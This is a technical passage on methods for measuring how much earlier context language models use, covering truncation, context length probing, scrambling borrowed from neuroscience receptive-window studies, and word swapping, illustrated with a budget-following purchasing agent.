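| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. Loss fell at close to the predicted rates, though they had not fitted the exponents to those curves. With TinyStories' β, learning to look ten times further back takes about 58 times as much data. A model may therefore have a short reach because it had too little training data, even when the test text and the architecture allow a longer one.

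In these experiments $n^*$ reached only a few tens of tokens, so they don't support conclusions about a budget 200,000 tokens back. The correlations in WikiText also change slope at longer distances, and the theory uses only the part before the change. Developers can also train on text with more long-range dependence than usual. *EntropyLong* (2025) describes training sequences of 128,000 tokens whose distant parts are known to be related, because the method checks how much information each earlier passage provides about the later text.

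### The contribution of word order

Distant text can help a model simply by containing relevant words. Barenholtz tried to measure separately how much the order of those words helps. Llama 3.1 8B predicts a 30-token target from the middle of each document, using preceding text that doubles in length from 1 token to 1,024. At each length, the model predicts the target twice, once from the real context and once from the same tokens in random order. For each extension of the context, Barenholtz calculates the drop in perplexity per added token, then subtracts the result for the scrambled text from the result for the real text.

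The ten collections contained 449 documents in seven languages, from novels and news to spontaneous conversation. The benefit of order was still positive at the longest distances and declined roughly in inverse proportion to distance, with the average exponent of 1.04 given earlier. Barenholtz calls this the contextual persistence law. A second model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern on the collections tested with both models. DNA and protein sequences, tested with models trained on them, did not follow the law, which makes it less likely that the method produces such curves from any structured sequence.

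In a control with random tokens, which have no dependence between them, perplexity still fell as the context grew, approximately as a power law with an exponent near 1.3. Presumably the model needed some context to identify the type of text. Subtracting the result for the scrambled version removed the effect almost completely. For any method that relies on loss, a falling curve, including one of loss by position, is therefore weak evidence of long-range structure without a control like this one.

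Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time, in 20 works of fiction and 20 talks. About 90% of the sentences near the target helped the prediction. Beyond 500 tokens the share was 55–60%, not far above the 50% expected if removing a sentence helped or hurt at random. The long tail thus consists of many small contributions, and most individual sentences at that distance would probably not show a measurable effect.

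### Choosing or planting long dependencies

For a baseline, a researcher can run a strong model on the intended test text and plot its loss against context length, for both intact and scrambled context. If the gap between the curves stops growing at 500 tokens, a reach of 500 tokens on that text is not evidence of a weakness in the model. Web pages would be a better test text than poems, and code would be better than novels because Kim found that influence fades more slowly in code.

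Agent logs need extra care because models write much of them. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated text with a 160-million-parameter model at different temperatures and measured correlations between parts of speech. At a temperature of 1, the correlations fell as a power law, as in human writing. At 1.6, they disappeared much faster. At 0.4, they never disappeared, because the text got stuck in repeating patterns. Changing the temperature used to write a test log can therefore change how far dependence reaches in the log itself.

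The alternative is to generate sequences with dependencies of known size. *L-CUBE*, a benchmark from 2026, generates hierarchical sequences of numbers for which the exact probability of every continuation is known, so researchers can calculate what share of the available information a model extracts as the context grows. Transformers captured the long-range patterns at every length tested, while recurrent models eventually plateaued. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) proposes a similar generator, with a setting for how fast the information shared between blocks grows. Number sequences are useful for comparing architectures, but they can't be used to test an existing agent.

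To test how far dependence reaches in text, the dependency has to be in ordinary language and should blend in with the text around it. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) criticises synthetic tests in which the planted fact is unrelated to the surrounding text. It uses artificial biographies instead, so that the fact to be found looks like all the others.

In the purchasing example, the researcher could set the budget at $5,000 in half of the runs and $50,000 in the other half, with a task that calls for the $600 lens whenever the budget allows it. The budget and the correct choice, which are 499 steps apart, then share 1 bit of information. If the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time under both budgets, its choice shares 0.53 bits with the budget, as much as two neighbouring letters share in the A/B sequence, and if it chooses correctly 50% of the time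 under both, its choice shares none.

This works only if nothing later in the log reveals the budget. If a note at step 480 reads "$300 left", the agent can make the right choice by looking back 20 steps. To check, the researcher can show a strong model only the last 20 steps and ask it to guess which budget the user set. If it does better than chance, those steps contain information about the budget, and a correct purchase no longer shows that the agent is using the instruction from step 1.

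## Shortening the context

The most direct way to measure how much context a model uses is to give it less. A researcher records the model's next-token probabilities with all the earlier text in place, then runs the model on only the last n tokens and compares the results. Repeating this for many values of n gives the smallest window that reproduces the full-context output to within a stated tolerance ε:

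$$n^{*}=\min\{\,n : D(p_{\text{full}},\,p_m)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } m\ge n\,\}$$

Here $p_m$ is the model's distribution given the last $m$ tokens, and $D$ is a measure of difference such as TV, KL or the change in loss. The condition covers every longer window because the difference doesn't always shrink as $m$ grows. A model may match its full-context output at 100 tokens and differ from it again at 300.

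For the purchasing agent, the output to measure is a single choice. If the agent chooses without reasoning first, each window length takes one run, and doubling the window from the last step to all 500 takes ten runs. But if a note at step 480 reads "$300 left", truncation will give a reach of only about 20 steps, even if the agent would have used the original message if the note were missing. Truncation measures what old text adds to the newer text, so a short reach doesn't prove that the model ignores everything older.

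### Context length probing

A single run of a model covers many context lengths. When the model reads a segment, its first prediction uses one token of context, its second uses two, and so on. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, slide a window of 1,023 tokens along a document, one token at a time. With one run per token in the document, the model predicts each token, except those near the start, from every context length between 1 and 1,023.

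They then compute the KL divergence D(c) between the prediction from c tokens and the prediction from the longest context. The token c places back gets a score equal to the drop in divergence when the window grows to include it:

$$\Delta(c)=D(c-1)-D(c)$$

In a passage where an owl swoops through a dining room, the target is "birds" in the phrase "mortally afraid of birds". The divergence falls sharply when the window grows to include "owl" and "swoop". A token's score can be negative if adding it moves the prediction further from its final form. The score also depends on what follows the token, so if the passage mentioned the owl again later, the later mention would probably get most of the score.

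Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in loss came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens, but its loss on proper nouns kept improving throughout the range of context lengths. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict with very short contexts, but from 162 tokens they were easier than common nouns.

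The documents came to only about 20,000 tokens, yet the project used 318 core-days of computing, including discarded runs. A strided version starts the window only at every k-th token, which cuts the number of runs by a factor of k. Each target token has predictions at only every k-th context length, but these lengths differ between targets, so the average curve still covers them all. The scores for a single target become coarser because each belongs to a block of k tokens. For an agent's log, blocks about the size of a step would be detailed enough for most purposes.

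### Results from older models

Khandelwal and colleagues defined the effective context of their LSTMs as the length at which perplexity came within 1–2% of its value with unlimited context. It was about 150 tokens on newspaper articles and 250 on Wikipedia, the source of the often-quoted figure of 200. Changing the network's size or training settings altered the perplexity but not this length. The context needed varied greatly with the type of word being predicted, from about 10 tokens for determiners such as "the" to about 50 for frequent words and more than 200 for infrequent ones.

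They also tested how much word order mattered, using 300 tokens of context. Shuffling a 20-token stretch raised the loss much only if it was the most recent 20 tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with unrelated text did raise the loss, so the network was still using the words themselves, and it seemed to retain a rough idea of the topic. For words whose only earlier appearances were more than 50 tokens back, deleting those appearances raised perplexity by 2%, whereas deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) similarly found that long contexts help transformers predict text, but that the detailed syntax and content of those contexts matter much less.

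By 2021 some transformers could accept 8,000 tokens, and Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, tested whether these models used that much context. Their main model was the 490-million-parameter Routing Transformer, which groups related tokens so that attention can reach distant ones with less computation. On old books, its perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens. Longer contexts also didn't help it pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates.

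Longer context did help the model predict some tokens. About a tenth of the targets were words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and predictions of these kept improving up to 8,000 tokens of context. On infrequent words, perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200, so the first window that meets a tolerance may understate reach. The benefit also depended on the kind of book, and continuous fiction benefited up to about 5,000 tokens. In one example, the model had to predict the "V" of "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the previous heading, "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed that previous heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the target "V" rose by more than 10.

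These models are far weaker than current ones, but the difference between the average and the chapter heading is still relevant because it comes from how the researchers summarised the results.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose distant text lowers the loss on 5% of tokens by 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and does nothing for the rest. Each of those tokens becomes about 1.5 times as likely, but the average loss falls by only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 nats, and perplexity by about 2%. A researcher who ignores differences of 1–2% might report that the distant text has no effect.

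The purchasing agent is a more extreme case. If step 500 has 400 tokens and one of them decides between the lenses, removing the budget from the context might cut that token's probability from 74% to 10%, which increases its loss by 2 nats. Averaged over the step, the increase is 0.005 nats, or 0.5% in perplexity. The truncated context would pass even the 1% test, although the agent would probably buy a different lens.

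Theory also predicts small average gains. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a proof by Sharan and colleagues that when the past and future of a text share a limited amount of information, longer contexts can bring only marginal gains on average. If they share 1,000 bits, for example, an ideal predictor that sees the last 100,000 tokens does at most about 0.01 bits per token worse than one that sees everything, though the information it misses could include a specific detail such as the budget.

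One remedy is to measure the loss only on tokens that need distant text. Fang and colleagues' LongPPL metric does this. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a token counts as a "key token" if a reference model's loss on it is clearly lower with the full context than with a recent chunk, and if the model can predict it reasonably well with the full context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used government reports of about 32,000 tokens and a recent chunk of 4,096 tokens, and found that 1.42% of tokens were key tokens. If removing the distant text made each key token seven times less likely, overall perplexity would rise by only about 3%.

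*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity on long texts is a poor guide to how well models do on long-context tasks, while LongPPL correlates with it strongly. However, the number of key tokens per report ranged from 6 to 7,127, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* excludes documents with fewer than 10 because their results are unstable. LongPPL also can't measure a dependence that the reference model misses, even if the model under test relies on it strongly.

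Average loss can also hide many small changes that cancel out. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly doubled the context of three models, up to 64,000 tokens, and checked how this affected the prediction of each token in six books. When the context of one model, Yi, grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 40% of tokens became easier to predict and 35% became harder, but average loss fell by only 0.009 nats.

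This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that only a small set of tokens benefited. But Hu and colleagues counted every change without setting a noise floor, so their percentages don't measure how many changes matter. They also found that longer contexts made the models more confident even when their top prediction was wrong. Some of the fall in loss may therefore come from sharper probabilities rather than from information in the distant text.

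### Minimal context length

Researchers can avoid averaging by measuring how much context each token needs. Vakilian and colleagues define a token's minimal context length as the fewest immediately preceding tokens the model needs to rank the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the second-ranked token's. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six collections of text. They cut the short stories, news and Wikipedia text to 1,000 tokens, while the government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters were 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long. The search started at 32 tokens and lengthened the window by 16 or 64 at a time, so it can't distinguish a token that needs 3 tokens of context from one that needs 30.

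Most passages needed only the shortest windows, and the number needing longer ones fell roughly as a power law in window length. The exponent was between 2 and 2.5 for the short documents, so at twice the length, the number of passages was a quarter or less of what it had been. For the long documents, the exponent was between 1.5 and 2, and the number fell to between 25% and 35% with each doubling. The pattern was similar in eight languages and in Python code. It was slightly stronger in the written reasoning of another language model, which suggests that long stretches of an agent's own reasoning may also be easy to predict from nearby text. *How Much Context Does Natural Language Actually Require?* similarly finds that for more than 80% of tokens, the most recent tenth of the context is enough to give the same top prediction.

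These figures apply only to tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently, because Vakilian and colleagues discarded the rest. A purchasing decision where the model gives the options similar probabilities would be excluded, even though the budget could easily change the outcome. Short contexts are also enough for fewer passages when the whole next-token distribution must resemble the full-context one. For Llama 3 on government reports, 96 tokens were enough for 75% of passages by the original definition but only 36% by this one. On Wikipedia, 64 tokens were enough for 78% and 32% respectively.

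Vakilian and colleagues built a detector for tokens that need more than local context. It compares the model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with those from the full context and flags the token if they differ widely. This doesn't require the true next word. With a suitable threshold, the detector flagged 80–90% of the tokens that a test using the true next word had classed as long-context, and fewer than 10% of the others. At 6,000 tokens, it added 6–8% to the computing time. A researcher with access to token probabilities could run it over an agent's log to choose which decisions to test more carefully, although a flag shows only that something more than 32 tokens back affects the prediction.

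### Comparing people with models

A truncation test requires only an output, so it also works on people. Liu and Ding gave language models 100-word passages in which they kept the last few words intact and removed the earlier words, shuffled them or replaced them with random ones. They call the divergence between the resulting prediction and the full-context prediction the local-prediction deficit. They varied the length of the intact window and the number of words since the start of the sentence, each from 1 to 20, which let them separate the effect of distance from that of sentence structure.

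In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the deficit fell as a power law of window length, with an additional sudden drop when the window reached past the start of the current sentence. Once the model had the complete sentence, more words made little difference. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such drop. The drop also appeared in 1,000-word passages and in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and it matches the sentence-boundary effect that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found in activations.

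The models seemed to detect the boundary mainly from its punctuation. Removing the last punctuation mark almost eliminated the effect, while replacing nouns and verbs to make the sentences meaningless only weakened it. An agent's log contains line breaks, brackets and markers between messages. If these act like full stops, two logs with the same content but different layouts could give different measured reaches.

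In the human version, 100 Chinese speakers continued 50 passages that each stopped 10 words into a sentence, with an intact window of 8 to 12 words. Their deficit also dropped near the sentence boundary, but less sharply, and the drop came at 9 words, before the window contained the whole sentence. Liu and Ding suggest that people can infer where a sentence began without seeing the punctuation. The evidence is thin, however, because the 5,000 answers amount to about ten for each version of each passage. Two sets of ten answers would differ considerably even if the passages were identical, so the human noise floor is high. The location of the drop is therefore more informative than the size of the human deficit. The experiment also did not test how people use text from thousands of words ago.

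### Side effects of cutting

Shortening a context removes information, but it also changes the positions of the remaining tokens. If a researcher keeps the last 100 tokens of a 6,000-token passage, those tokens move from positions 5,901–6,000 to positions 1–100, and a transformer's attention depends on position. Vakilian and colleagues avoided this shift by giving the model the entire passage and masking the older part from attention. The mask has to apply to every remaining token, not just the last one, because otherwise information from the older part will reach the last token through the others. For example, in one model that Sun and colleagues tested, attention reaches back only 256 tokens at each layer, but the 22 layers together cover about 5,000.

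Input length can also have its own effect on loss. In the Routing Transformer, loss on the last 20 or so tokens of the input rose as the input got longer, apparently because of how the model groups tokens. A truncation test on those tokens would have made distant context look harmful. Sun and colleagues noticed this problem and measured loss on tokens slightly further from the end.

Cutting from the front also removes the opening tokens. Transformers often give these tokens, called attention sinks, a large share of their attention regardless of content, and some models make much worse predictions when they are removed from the cache. When the researcher reruns the model on the shortened text, the new first token can partly take over this role, but keeping any special start-of-text token is safer. For an agent, the opening also contains the system prompt and tool descriptions. Without them,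 the agent may be unable to place an order, and its behaviour will change for reasons unrelated to the budget.

The model may also be unused to starting in the middle of a text. Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM had 25% higher perplexity with 13 tokens of context than with unlimited context. They cite another team's LSTM, trained on 13-token contexts, that was only about 8% worse than its unlimited counterpart, and they attribute the difference between the two results to training. If they are right, most of the 25% came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this unfamiliarity matters less for large models, because developers usually train them on chunks that begin at arbitrary points in documents. That argument is weaker for agents, whose later training consists largely of conversations that start at the beginning.

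### Removing only the irrelevant text

Keeping the beginning and end of a prompt and deleting the middle preserves the opening tokens, but it may delete the evidence the model needs. Arjmandi (2026) measured how much this matters in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*. One of the tests, BABILong, hides short facts, such as where John went, in the text of old books and asks a question about them. Arjmandi shortened each of 240 prompts in two ways. The naive method removed the middle regardless of what it contained, and the distractor-aware method kept every fact and removed only book text. The table gives the share of correct answers with the full prompt and with a quarter of it.

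| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Only book text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 31% | 95% |

When the shortened prompt preserves the facts, none of the models needs the long prompt, and the two weaker models do significantly better without the extra text. The small gains for Opus and GPT-5.5 are within the noise. The naive method makes every model appear to need the long prompt because it doesn't preserve the facts. A second test asks models to trace connections through a long list. Removing the middle lowered scores by 0.35 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but removing only irrelevant connections produced no significant change.

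Arjmandi attributes this to the naive method usually having deleted the answer. Only 0.8% of the shortened BABILong prompts kept all the facts. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since many questions depend on only one or two of the facts, and the models still answered some correctly. In the list test, 26% of the shortened prompts still contained enough information to work out the correct answer.

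The distractor-aware method requires knowing in advance which text matters, and that judgement can be wrong even in an artificial task. In a third test, the model had to reproduce a specific earlier reply in a long conversation. Arjmandi kept that reply, the similar exchanges that could be confused with it and the final request, but Sonnet's score still fell by 0.11. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns contained useful conversational context. Deciding which steps are irrelevant would be even harder in a real agent log.

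Deleting evidence is a flaw only when the aim is to measure the effect of length. When the aim is to measure reach, the drop after deletion is the result, provided the researcher knows what the cut removed. In the purchasing agent's log, deleting only the budget sentence and any later notes that repeat it tests whether the choice of lens depends on the budget. Keeping the budget and deleting hundreds of steps about unrelated purchases tests whether the log's length interferes with the agent's use of the budget. If the agent buys the $600 lens with the full log but the $250 lens after the unrelated steps are deleted, it can follow the budget, and something in those steps interfered.

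## Scrambling earlier material

Scrambling the earlier part of a context changes the order of its words but keeps the words themselves, whereas shortening the context removes both. Scrambling also keeps the context the same length, so the passage where the researcher measures the response doesn't move. Neuroscientists developed the method to find out how much of a film or story affects each part of the brain, and it has to be adapted for language models.

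### Scrambled films and stories

A brain area's temporal receptive window is the stretch of past input that can affect its present response. To measure it, Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, scanned people's brains while they watched silent films played forwards, backwards, and cut into pieces in random order. Hasson, Rubin and colleagues' slides on the experiment, *Neurocinematics*, give piece lengths of about 4, 12 and 36 seconds and a sample of eight viewers. An area that responds only to what is on the screen should respond to a shot the same way wherever it comes, while an area whose response depends on the plot should respond differently when the preceding half-minute is different.

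Early visual areas responded reliably to every version. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008) report in *The Arrow of Time*, a commentary on the experiment, that two higher areas needed pieces of about 12 seconds to respond reliably, and three others needed about 36 seconds.

Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, then used a seven-minute recording of a comedian-style storyteller telling a story to a live audience. They cut the recording into 608 words (0.7 seconds long on average), 69 sentences (7.7 seconds) or 11 paragraphs (38 seconds), and shuffled the pieces. They also played the recording backwards. Each version yielded usable data from 11 of the 15 participants.

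### Agreement between listeners

Nobody knows in advance how a brain area should respond to a seven-minute story, so the researchers used the other listeners as the prediction. This is intersubject correlation. For each small volume of brain tissue, called a voxel, they correlated one listener's activity over time, $x_k(t)$, with the average activity of all the others, and then averaged over the N listeners:

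$$r_k=\mathrm{corr}\big(x_k(t),\,\bar{x}_{-k}(t)\big)\qquad \mathrm{ISC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

If a voxel responds to the story, its activity rises and falls at the same moments in different people. Activity that comes from a listener's own thoughts, or from scanner noise, isn't synchronized across people. Slow signals can still correlate by chance, so Lerner and colleagues made 1,000 artificial versions of each signal with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations but random timing. They counted a response as reliable if the real correlation was significantly higher than those from the artificial signals.

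Other researchers use a fixed cutoff. Lee and Chen (2024), in *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, required a correlation above 0.2 in data from 12 people who had watched a scrambled film. How strict such a cutoff is depends on how the researcher calculates the correlation. If listeners share a fifth of the variance in a voxel's activity, two of them will correlate at 0.2, but one listener will correlate at about 0.38 with the average of ten others, because averaging removes much of the noise.

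The classification rule assigns each voxel to the most heavily scrambled version that still produces a reliable response. The table shows the pattern for the story.

| Most scrambled version with a reliable response | Average piece | Example of an area |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards | none intact | Early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled words | 0.7 seconds | Areas next to early auditory cortex |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.7 seconds | Posterior superior temporal gyrus |
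| Shuffled paragraphs | 38 seconds | Precuneus |
| Intact story only | 7 minutes | Medial prefrontal cortex |

The windows lengthen from areas that process sound to areas involved in understanding a narrative. Hasson reports in *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* (2025) that a later experiment with electrodes, which record electrical activity directly, found a similar hierarchy.

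The rule gives only a range for each window. The precuneus needed 12-second pieces of film but 38-second paragraphs of the story. These results are compatible because the story experiment tested no lengths between sentences and paragraphs. Piece length also overstates the intact context, because a moment near the start of a piece has almost no intact past, and the average intact past is only about half the piece's length.

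Windows also depend on the material. In *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech*, Farbood, Heeger and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 18 experienced pianists who heard a Brahms concerto scrambled by measure, phrase and section. The windows again grew longer with distance from early auditory cortex, but the map of windows overlapped only partly with the one for speech. A model's layers may likewise have different windows for prose and for tool results.

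### What a loss of agreement means

Lerner and colleagues found that brain activity fluctuated just as strongly in the scrambled versions, even in areas where it no longer matched across listeners. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte suggest that higher areas may stop tracking a film that makes no sense, and that their activity may be driven internally instead. In that case, the loss of matching activity would show that an area needs coherent input, but not that it combines 36 seconds of it.

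They also point out that an area with a long window might respond to a pattern that takes 36 seconds to unfold, or it might detect something brief and keep responding for 36 seconds. The purchasing agent could have either kind of dependence. It needs to retain one number to remember a $5,000 limit, but it may need to combine hundreds of steps to work out that it has spent $4,700.

Lerner and colleagues ran a more direct test, called unscrambling. They cut up the brain's response to the scrambled story, put the parts back in the original order, and correlated the result with the response to the intact story. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus, the response to a sentence was similar whether or not the sentence was in its original place. At the temporo-parietal junction, only the reordered responses to whole paragraphs matched, and in the medial prefrontal cortex none did. Brain scanners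 measure changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity and blur it over several seconds, so the researchers had to exclude the 46% of sentences shorter than 6 seconds. A language model's activations have no such blur, so the same test would work on single words.

### A procedure for a language model

A deterministic model responds identically every time it reads the same text, so eleven copies would agree perfectly on any scrambled story, and the classification rule would assign every layer the shortest possible window. A weaker version of this problem arises with people, since everyone in a condition hears the same scrambled story, and a brain area could in principle combine the same wrong context in the same way in all of them. A model should therefore be tested with the comparison used in unscrambling, between responses to the same passage after different preceding text.

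The researcher holds a final passage fixed, such as the last 200 tokens, and records the model's next-token probabilities or activations across it. They leave the d tokens before this passage intact, divide everything older into units, and shuffle the units. A unit can be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a turn of conversation. They repeat this with K different shuffles and average the change from the intact version:

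$$S(d,u)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(r_{\text{intact}},\,r_k\big)$$

Here u is the kind of unit, $r_k$ is the response after the k-th shuffle, and D is a measure of difference such as TV. The model's reach for the order of those units is the distance d beyond which S stays below the chosen threshold. The film and story experiments couldn't vary d and u separately, because the intact past at any moment could never be longer than the piece containing that moment.

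Comparing the shuffled runs with one another is the closest equivalent to comparing listeners, and it helps explain why shuffling changed the model's response. If the responses after different shuffles resemble each other but all differ from the response to the original order, the model is probably reacting to disorder in general. If they also differ from each other, the particular order matters.

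Some details of the shuffle can affect the result. Farbood and colleagues prevented any two consecutive segments from staying together in their original order, which would otherwise happen at least once in 58% of random orders of seven sections. They also added 10-millisecond crossfades to remove clicks where segments met. Shuffled text can have similar artefacts, such as a capital letter in the middle of a sentence. Full stops need particular care, because Liu and Ding found that models detect sentence boundaries mainly from punctuation. A word-level shuffle that scatters the full stops therefore changes the apparent sentence structure as well as the word order. Keeping the punctuation in place avoids this.

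### Scrambling tests on artificial networks

*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeat of the story experiment on a computer. It used a multi-timescale LSTM, in which different units forget at different rates. The researchers used scans of seven people listening to stories to fit a formula for each voxel that predicted its response from the LSTM's activations. They then gave the LSTM 100 scrambled versions of a new story and used the formulas to predict each voxel's response.

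Each of the 100 versions took only another run of the model, so nobody had to listen to them all. The researchers scored the reliability of each person's voxels by how much the predicted response varied, instead of measuring agreement between people. In simulations, this score behaved like intersubject correlation.

The predicted windows lengthened from auditory cortex towards the parietal lobe, as in the original experiment. Some frontal areas had shorter windows than Lerner and colleagues had found. A later replication and a computer version using GPT-2 also found this difference. Windows varied considerably between people, and the single-voxel results suggested that broad areas are less uniform than the original map implies.

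This is good evidence that the LSTM's activations contain information on several timescales. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because each prediction is calculated from those activations and can't depend on information they no longer contain. Real recordings would provide a check. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection that includes scrambled versions of a nine-minute story, which a researcher could also give to a current language model.

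In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) tested scrambling on an artificial language whose structure they knew exactly. The language has nine symbols, or "letters". Three letters make a word, three words make a sentence, and two further levels of grouping produce sequences of 81 letters. They trained a four-layer network to classify these sequences. Every layer had the same range of time constants, which set how long its units retain a trace of the input, so the design did not give later layers a longer memory.

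One study shuffled the input in pieces of different sizes, from one letter to several whole sequences, and then put each layer's responses back in the original order. For each layer, it made a table of how similar the activity was at every pair of moments, and correlated the table for the intact input with the table for the reordered responses. It defined the layer's window as the piece size at which this correlation fell to half its maximum.

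The window grew roughly exponentially with depth, from about 1.2 letters in the first layer to 113 in the fourth. Each layer receives input that the layer below has already combined over time, so windows can lengthen through the network even when the layers have identical time constants. A layer's window therefore can't be inferred from the timescales of its units.

The fourth layer recovered once the pieces were longer than a training sequence. The 81-letter structure of the language thus limited its window, and the figure of 113 probably comes from interpolating between widely spaced piece sizes. The experiment is a useful check on the method because scrambling revealed a hierarchy that the researchers had built into the data. It doesn't show that the layers of a large transformer have similar windows, because the network was small and had a specialised form of memory.

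### How much information survives

A model may do badly when earlier text is scrambled because it has lost information or because it was not trained on such text. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) separated these explanations by both training and testing transformers on damaged contexts. They measured usable information, which is how much a version of the older text lowers the loss of a model trained to use it.

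Either shuffling the words within each sentence of the older text or deleting every word except the nouns removed less than 15% of the usable information. For example, if the intact text lowered the loss by 0.1 nats, the damaged text would still lower it by more than 0.085. For these models, which were about the size of GPT-2 and trained on Wikipedia, most of the benefit of older text came from which words it contained.

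The loss for a particular decision can be much larger than that average. If the user's message is "Never spend more than $5,000 in total on laboratory equipment", keeping only the nouns leaves something like "total laboratory equipment". This preserves the topic, which helps predict most later words, but the agent no longer has a spending limit.

Unlike Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM, newer models make some use of distant word order. Barenholtz measured a small benefit at about 1,000 tokens, so this result doesn't contradict O'Connor and Andreas. It also doesn't show whether order matters 200,000 tokens back.

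Training a separate model for each kind of scrambling is impractical for a large commercial model, so the researcher has to allow for the effect of unfamiliar text. Jain and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They compared the multi-timescale LSTM's predictions for a stretch of story after the real preceding stretch, after nothing, and after random stretches from elsewhere in the same story. The LSTM did worse after random stretches than after nothing when they had cut the story into pieces of a fixed number of words, but better when they had cut it at sentence or paragraph boundaries. Scrambled context can thus be more harmful than missing context, and it is safer to cut at natural boundaries.

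### Scrambling an agent's log

For the purchasing agent, the natural unit to shuffle is a step, with each tool call kept next to its result. The researcher would leave the system prompt and step 500 in place, shuffle the other steps, and record how often the agent buys the $600 lens.

Suppose the agent wrote "$900 left" at step 450 and "$300 left" at step 480. In about half of the shuffles, the "$900 left" note will come later. An agent that trusts the most recent note might buy the expensive lens in those runs and the cheap one in the rest. The average change would be large even though the agent was using its notes sensibly, and comparing the shuffled runs would show why. An agent that added up its purchases instead could get $4,700 in any order, so its choice might not change.

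An unchanged choice doesn't show that the agent ignores its earlier context, because a step-level shuffle leaves the wording of the user's message intact. The shuffle may also make the message easier to use by moving it from step 1 to step 490. To keep distances roughly constant, the researcher can shuffle steps only within blocks of, say, 20, so that nothing moves by more than 19 steps. They can also keep the user's message at step 1 and shuffle the rest, but this tests whether the agent can follow the user's budget when its history is out of order. Any effect may then come from the disordered history rather than from the budget.

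Scrambling is most useful when the agent needs to know the sequence of events, such as whether a supplier cancelled an order before or after the agent paid for it. For a single fact like the budget, changing the fact is a more direct test.

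## Swapping earlier words or passages

Swapping replaces earlier text with different text of the same kind, which changes the content of the context but keeps its length and grammar roughly the same. A researcher can swap one word and measure how far past it the model's responses still differ. They can also swap a whole passage and measure how much of the following text the model must process before its responses match those it gave after the original passage. Both procedures hold the later text fixed, so they measure direct effects.

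### Swapping one word

The researcher runs the model on a text and records its activations at every position. They then replace one word with a plausible alternative, run the model again and subtract. A model that reads from left to right can't respond to a word it hasn't reached, so any difference before the swapped word is noise. After it, a single pair of runs gives the size of the change at every distance up to the end of the text. Averaging over many texts and swaps gives the influence curve:

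$$\theta(\Delta)=\frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|a_i(k+\Delta)-a_i^{(k)}(k+\Delta)\big|$$

Here $a_i(j)$ is one number in the model's activation at word j of text i, $a_i^{(k)}$ is the same number after swapping word k, and Δ is the distance between the swapped word and the response. Dividing by θ(0) makes the curve start at 1.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere applied this formula to the smallest GPT-2, using 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. They removed punctuation and capital letters, and used a second model to generate the five most likely alternatives for each word. They had less data for long distances, because only swaps in the first 100 words can be measured 500 words later. They then fitted the mixture of an exponential and a power law separately to each number in each layer. Influence lasted longer in later layers,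 and all three parameters of the mixture contributed to this. The table gives median values.

| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Power law's share at distance zero (c) | 11% (layer 1) | 27% (layer 11) |
| Loss of the exponential part with each word (from b) | 99% (layer 2) | 50% (layer 6) |
| Loss of the power-law part with each doubling of distance (from a) | 51% (layer 3) | 30% (layer 12) |

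Even in the last layers, most of a word's immediate influence came from the exponential part. But the power-law part lasted so much longer that, in the final layer, it contributed about 20 times as much over the whole window.

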